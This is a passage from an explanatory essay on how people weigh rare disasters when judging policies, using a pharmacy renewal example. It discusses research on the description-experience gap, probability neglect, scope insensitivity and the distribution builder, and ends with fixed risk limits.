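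The pharmacy can then use that answer to choose better cases. It can ask the panel what would be unacceptable, work out how it could happen, and add those cases to the random ones. It should then average the two kinds separately, because a combined set with five deaths in it would make almost any policy look terrible.

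## Do people weigh a rare disaster correctly when it is shown to them?

Once the pharmacy adds dangerous renewals to its scenarios, the panel can no longer overlook them, but it still has to decide how much weight to give them. People often give a rare outcome too much or too little weight, depending largely on how they learned about it.

In a *decision from description*, a person reads what could happen and how likely it is, as in a leaflet about side effects. In a *decision from experience*, they know only the outcomes they have encountered. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a childhood vaccine. Parents can read that up to 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 has seizures. Doctors can read this too, but they also remember many vaccinations after which nothing happened.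 A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93% chance of never having seen a seizure. Parents and doctors could therefore disagree about the vaccine even if they accept the same figures.

### Reading about a gamble and trying it out

Hertwig and colleagues gave 100 Israeli students choices between gambles for small amounts of real money. Half the students read descriptions of the gambles. The other half saw two buttons on a screen, and each click drew a random outcome from one of the gambles. They could draw as often as they liked at no cost before choosing which gamble to play for real. Four of the six problems offered a gamble or a sure amount:

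| Gamble | Sure alternative | Took the gamble after reading | Took the gamble after drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 points | Win 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | 36% | 72% |

Twice as many students accepted the last gamble, the one most like the pharmacy's policy, after drawing as after reading. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average. In every problem, the students who drew chose as if the rare outcome mattered less.

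Neither answer to the last problem is clearly a mistake, because the gamble loses 3.2 points on average and the alternative loses 3. Prospect theory, a leading account of how people choose between risks, multiplies the value of each outcome by a decision weight, which can differ from the outcome's probability. If a student minds losses in proportion to their size, they should take the gamble when 32 × weight is less than 3, or when the weight is below about 0.094. Their choice therefore shows only whether the weight is above or below 0.094, which is very close to the true probability of 0.1. Still, most students who read about the gamble refused it and most who drew from it accepted it, so a panel's verdict could depend on how it learned about a risk.

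Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled experiments of this kind, with about 6,600 participants and more than 76,000 choices. They measured the gap in two ways and found averages of 9.7 and 13.4 percentage points, much smaller than the original 36. The gap went in the expected direction in 21 of 33 datasets on one measure and 29 of 35 on the other. There were some signs that studies finding a gap were more likely to be published, but correcting for this didn't change the results.

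The average combines problems with very different gaps. When people chose between a gamble and a sure amount, the gap was about 20 points, and it grew as the rare outcome became rarer. When both options were gambles, the gap was much smaller, perhaps because both can contain rare outcomes whose effects cancel out. A proposal that adds a rare danger to an otherwise safe routine seems more like a choice between a gamble and a sure amount, though none of these experiments involved anything as serious as a death.

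### Never seeing the loss, and seeing it

Much of the gap arises because people stop drawing early. In the original experiment, students typically drew 15 times, about seven from each gamble. Wulff and colleagues found a median of 20 draws across the studies in which people could stop when they liked. In 36% of these trials, at least one possible outcome never appeared in the person's draws.

Small samples also tend to underrepresent a rare outcome even when it does appear. Hertwig and colleagues work through the case of 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% outcome. The expected number of appearances is two:

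| Times the outcome appears | Number of people |
|---|---|
| None or one | 392 |
| Two | 285 |
| Three or more | 323 |

More of them see the outcome too seldom than too often.

Students' choices followed what they had seen. In the problem with a possible loss of 32, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 (46%) who saw it at least as often as expected. That 46% is fairly close to the 36% among students who read the description. In this problem, most of the difference between students who saw outcomes and those who read the description may come from students who saw too few losses, but 13 people are too few to rule out other causes.

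Craig Fox and Liat Hadar suggested that the whole gap arises because people draw rare outcomes too seldom, and that people needn't be weighing those outcomes any differently. Barron and Ursino (2013) describe this objection in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*. If Fox and Hadar are right, psychologists wouldn't need a new theory of choice to explain the gap.

Wulff and colleagues tested this by selecting trials in which the frequencies people saw were within a tenth of the true ones. A gap remained in five of the six problems that had enough such trials to analyse. Other researchers have tried to remove the sampling error experimentally, for example by making everyone draw 100 times. The gap in those studies averaged 14.8 points, but forcing people to keep drawing changes how they search, so the studies don't cleanly isolate the cause.

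The cause of the remaining gap is unclear. Hertwig and colleagues thought that people pay most attention to recent draws, which would lead them to neglect a rare loss even in a long series. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. Wulff and colleagues found this pattern only when people chose when to stop drawing. These people may have stopped just after an outcome that decided their choice, so the pattern could appear even if they remembered the earlier draws.

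Studies that estimate decision weights from what people actually saw also conflict. In 12 analyses people underweight rare outcomes, and in 14 they overweight them. *Experience and rationality under risk* points out that the gap originally meant a difference in choices and didn't depend on such estimates. *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* reports a gap even when the outcomes are equally likely, so rarity can't be the only cause.

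Klingebiel and Zhu (2023), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, argue that the two groups also have different information. Someone who reads that the chance of a loss is 10% knows the true rate, but someone who has seen one loss in ten draws doesn't. Likewise, a panel that finds one dangerous renewal in 1,000 files is less certain of the rate than a panel that reads a reliable figure, so the two panels could reasonably act differently.

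### One vivid scenario

A detailed scenario can have the opposite effect. Suppose the panel reads about a patient who died because the pharmacy renewed an old prescription after a hospital had started her on a new drug. The panel should rate this outcome as equally bad whether it happens once in 1,000 renewals or once in a million. The probability matters only when the panel judges the policy, but by then its members may be thinking mainly about the patient.

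Sunstein argues that when an outcome arouses strong feelings, people focus on how bad it is and hardly consider how likely it is. He calls this *probability neglect*. The experiments with gambles don't test it, since a loss of 32 points cost a student 64 cents, which is unlikely to arouse strong feelings. But they suggest that stating the probability may not fully correct people's judgment, because people who read the exact chances often choose as if the rare outcome were more likely than it is.

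A small scenario set can encourage this neglect even in people who are perfectly calm. If one of ten scenarios is a disaster, the panel sees it in 10% of cases. The pharmacy's disaster costs 10,000 units and an ordinary renewal gains 1, so panels that simply average what they see would reach these results:

| What the panel judges | Share of disasters | Average value per case |
|---|---|---|
| 15 ordinary files | 0% | +1 |
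| Nine ordinary files and one disaster | 10% | −999 |
| All renewals, at the true rate | 0.1% | −9 |

If disasters happened only once in 100,000 renewals, the policy would be worth about +0.9 per case, but the results for both small sets would not change.

Even if a panel judges every case accurately, its verdict on the policy will depend on who chose the cases. Without lying or exaggerating, a manager who wants the policy can show the panel 15 random cases, which will nearly always all be harmless, and an opponent can include a real case in which someone died.

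### 2,000 birds or 200,000

The number of victims may also affect people's judgments too little. After the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska, Exxon commissioned tests of contingent valuation, in which researchers ask people what they would pay for something that has no market price. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked separate groups what they would pay to prevent the deaths of 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory waterfowl. The groups offered similar amounts, a result economists call *scope insensitivity*.

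One possible reason is that people respond to the kind of harm described, and picturing a dying bird feels much the same in all three versions. Each person also saw only one number, so, as with the number of entries in the music dictionaries, they had little idea whether it was large. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch suggested that people are paying for the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause, which needn't grow with the number of birds.

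Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, agrees that surveys can produce this result but argues that better ones generally avoid it. People may not understand what they would be paying for, or may doubt that anyone would provide it. They may also reasonably think that two proposals would achieve the same thing. For example, if buying a habitat protects five endangered species, someone whose questionnaire mentions only two of them may still offer what protecting all five is worth to them.

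Carson also disputes one of the best-known examples, Kahneman's report that Toronto residents would pay only slightly more to protect fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area of the province. Carson estimated from Kahneman's graph that they would pay about 50% more, and noted that nobody had published a statistical test of the difference. He counts more than 30 tests of scope that used independent samples, so the bird study is far from the only evidence. Both sides had a stake, since Exxon faced claims for damages and Carson had helped develop the method.

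Even if people pay more to prevent greater harm, it is hard to say how much more they should pay. Carson points out that economic theory usually predicts the direction of the difference but not its size. In *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016), Chapman, Bishop and colleagues were still debating with Desvousges and others what counts as an adequate response. A household that would give £20 to save 2,000 birds can't be expected to give £2,000 to save 200,000, because it has other uses for the money.

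The rating scale can cause the same pattern in the pharmacy panel's ratings, where a budget can't explain it because the panel isn't spending money. If the panel rates one death 80 on a harm scale from 0 to 100, it can't rate a hundred deaths above 100. An analyst who treats those ratings as amounts of harm will conclude that a hundred deaths are at most 25% worse than one. Asking how many single deaths would be as bad as the larger disaster would avoid this limit, though people might still find the comparison hard.

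### Arranging a hundred possible futures

Analysts can show people a whole distribution, with every outcome and how often it occurs, instead of isolated cases. In *Choosing Outcomes versus Choosing Products*, Goldstein, Johnson and Sharpe (2008) let people build their own distribution. They cite a study by Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler in which only 20% of people preferred the range of retirement incomes implied by their own investments to the range implied by a typical colleague's. People seem to have little idea what outcomes they are choosing when they choose investment funds.

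The researchers' tool, the *distribution builder*, shows 100 markers and rows from 0% to 200% of a person's income before retirement. The person drags the markers onto the rows, knowing that one marker represents them but not which one. When they finish, 99 markers disappear one by one, and the last shows the income they would get.

A budget stops people from putting every marker at the top. The tool gives each marker a price, based on what it would cost to obtain income in different market conditions, and the total has to fit:

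s₁o₁ + s₂o₂ + … + s₁₀₀o₁₀₀ ≤ budget

Here oᵢ is the income at marker i and sᵢ is its price, which is higher for worse conditions. As an invented example, suppose there are four markers, priced from worst to best at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the budget is 75. A person can put all four at 75%. They can also lower the worst to 60%, which saves 15 × 0.4 = 6, and use the savings to raise the best by 60 points to 135%. The average rises to about 86%, but they now have a one in four chance of retiring on 60% instead of 75%.

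These choices reveal how cautious a person is. If they use the budget as well as they can, the extra satisfaction from a little more income at each marker should be proportional to its price. Goldstein and colleagues assume that this extra satisfaction falls with income as o⁻ᵃ, where a higher a means more aversion to risk. Comparing the best and worst markers then gives:

a = ln(s_worst ÷ s_best) ÷ ln(o_best ÷ o_worst)

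For the person who chose 60% and 135%, *a* is ln(4) ÷ ln(2.25), or about 1.7. A more cautious person who gives up only 5 points at the bottom can raise the top to 95%, so *a* is about 4.5. The researchers fitted *a* to all the markers, and the median in their retirement tasks was 6.1.

The tool was tested on 152 American adults who had been saving for retirement for 5 to 30 years. Estimates of risk aversion from two distributions built in the same session correlated at 0.70 in the first year and 0.80 a year later. Estimates from the two different years correlated at 0.43 among the 75 people with usable results. The correlation was 0.58 among those who had saved at least $25,000, perhaps because they had thought more about the question.

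To test the builder's validity, the researchers had people choose between seven ready-made distributions, based on putting between 0% and 60% of their savings in shares. People who had seemed more willing to take risks in the builder tended to choose more variable outcomes, even a year later. But across eight tests, including some with small gambles, the builder accounted for only roughly 2% to 20% of the variation in people's choices. The tests didn't check how people had invested their real savings.

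The display also influenced the answers. The researchers told people that 75% was a typical goal and highlighted that row, which was also the income they could have without risk. In 55% of the distributions, 75% was the most common level. In a related experiment, the safe income was 60% but the recommended goal was still 75%, and people's markers clustered at both levels.

A more serious limitation for judging disasters is that the researchers strongly advised people not to risk an income below 25% and shaded those rows, so the results can't show how people would have treated the worst outcomes without guidance. The tool also can't show probabilities smaller than 1 in 100. The pharmacy's disaster would need a thousand markers, and people might pay little attention to a single one at the bottom.

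Goldstein and colleagues suggest that people could simulate the result many times, as pilots do in a flight simulator. This could give them a better sense of ordinary variation, but a set of 15 simulated retirements would not include a 1-in-100 disaster about 86% of the time. People would also need to see the full distribution while they practised.

### A fixed limit on disaster

The pharmacy could instead decide in advance how much risk of disaster it will accept:

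probability of disaster ≤ limit

In the builder, such a limit might allow no more than one marker below 25% and let people arrange the others as they liked. Once the limit is in place, small gains can't make up for breaking it, and nobody can change it by choosing different scenarios.

The panel would still have to decide how bad an outcome must be to count as a disaster. If it counts only deaths, the limit will not restrict how often a policy puts patients in hospital. It will also treat an error that kills one patient like an equally likely error that kills fifty, unless the panel sets separate limits for different numbers of deaths.

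It must also choose the limit and the period it covers. If each renewal carried a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, which sounds tiny, a chain that makes 200,000 renewals a year would have an 18% chance of at least one disaster each year. With a limit per renewal, that yearly risk could grow as the business did. A yearly limit would force a larger chain to make each renewal safer.

A strict limit can also rule out a beneficial policy. With the pharmacy's numbers, a limit of 1 in 100,000 would exclude a policy with a rate of 1 in 50,000, which would be worth about +0.8 per renewal. The panel has to decide whether the extra protection justifies losing that value. People using the distribution builder can see this kind of trade-off as they move the markers, but with a limit they can't see it unless someone works out what the limit would forbid.

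People who hardly distinguish 2,000 birds from 200,000 may not be much better at distinguishing a risk of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 10 million. Converting the probabilities into numbers of people may help. In a country with a billion renewals a year, a limit of 1 in 100,000 would allow up to 10,000 disasters a year, compared with up to 100 under a limit of 1 in 10 million. Someone would still have to estimate whether the policy meets either limit. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million renewals without a disaster.
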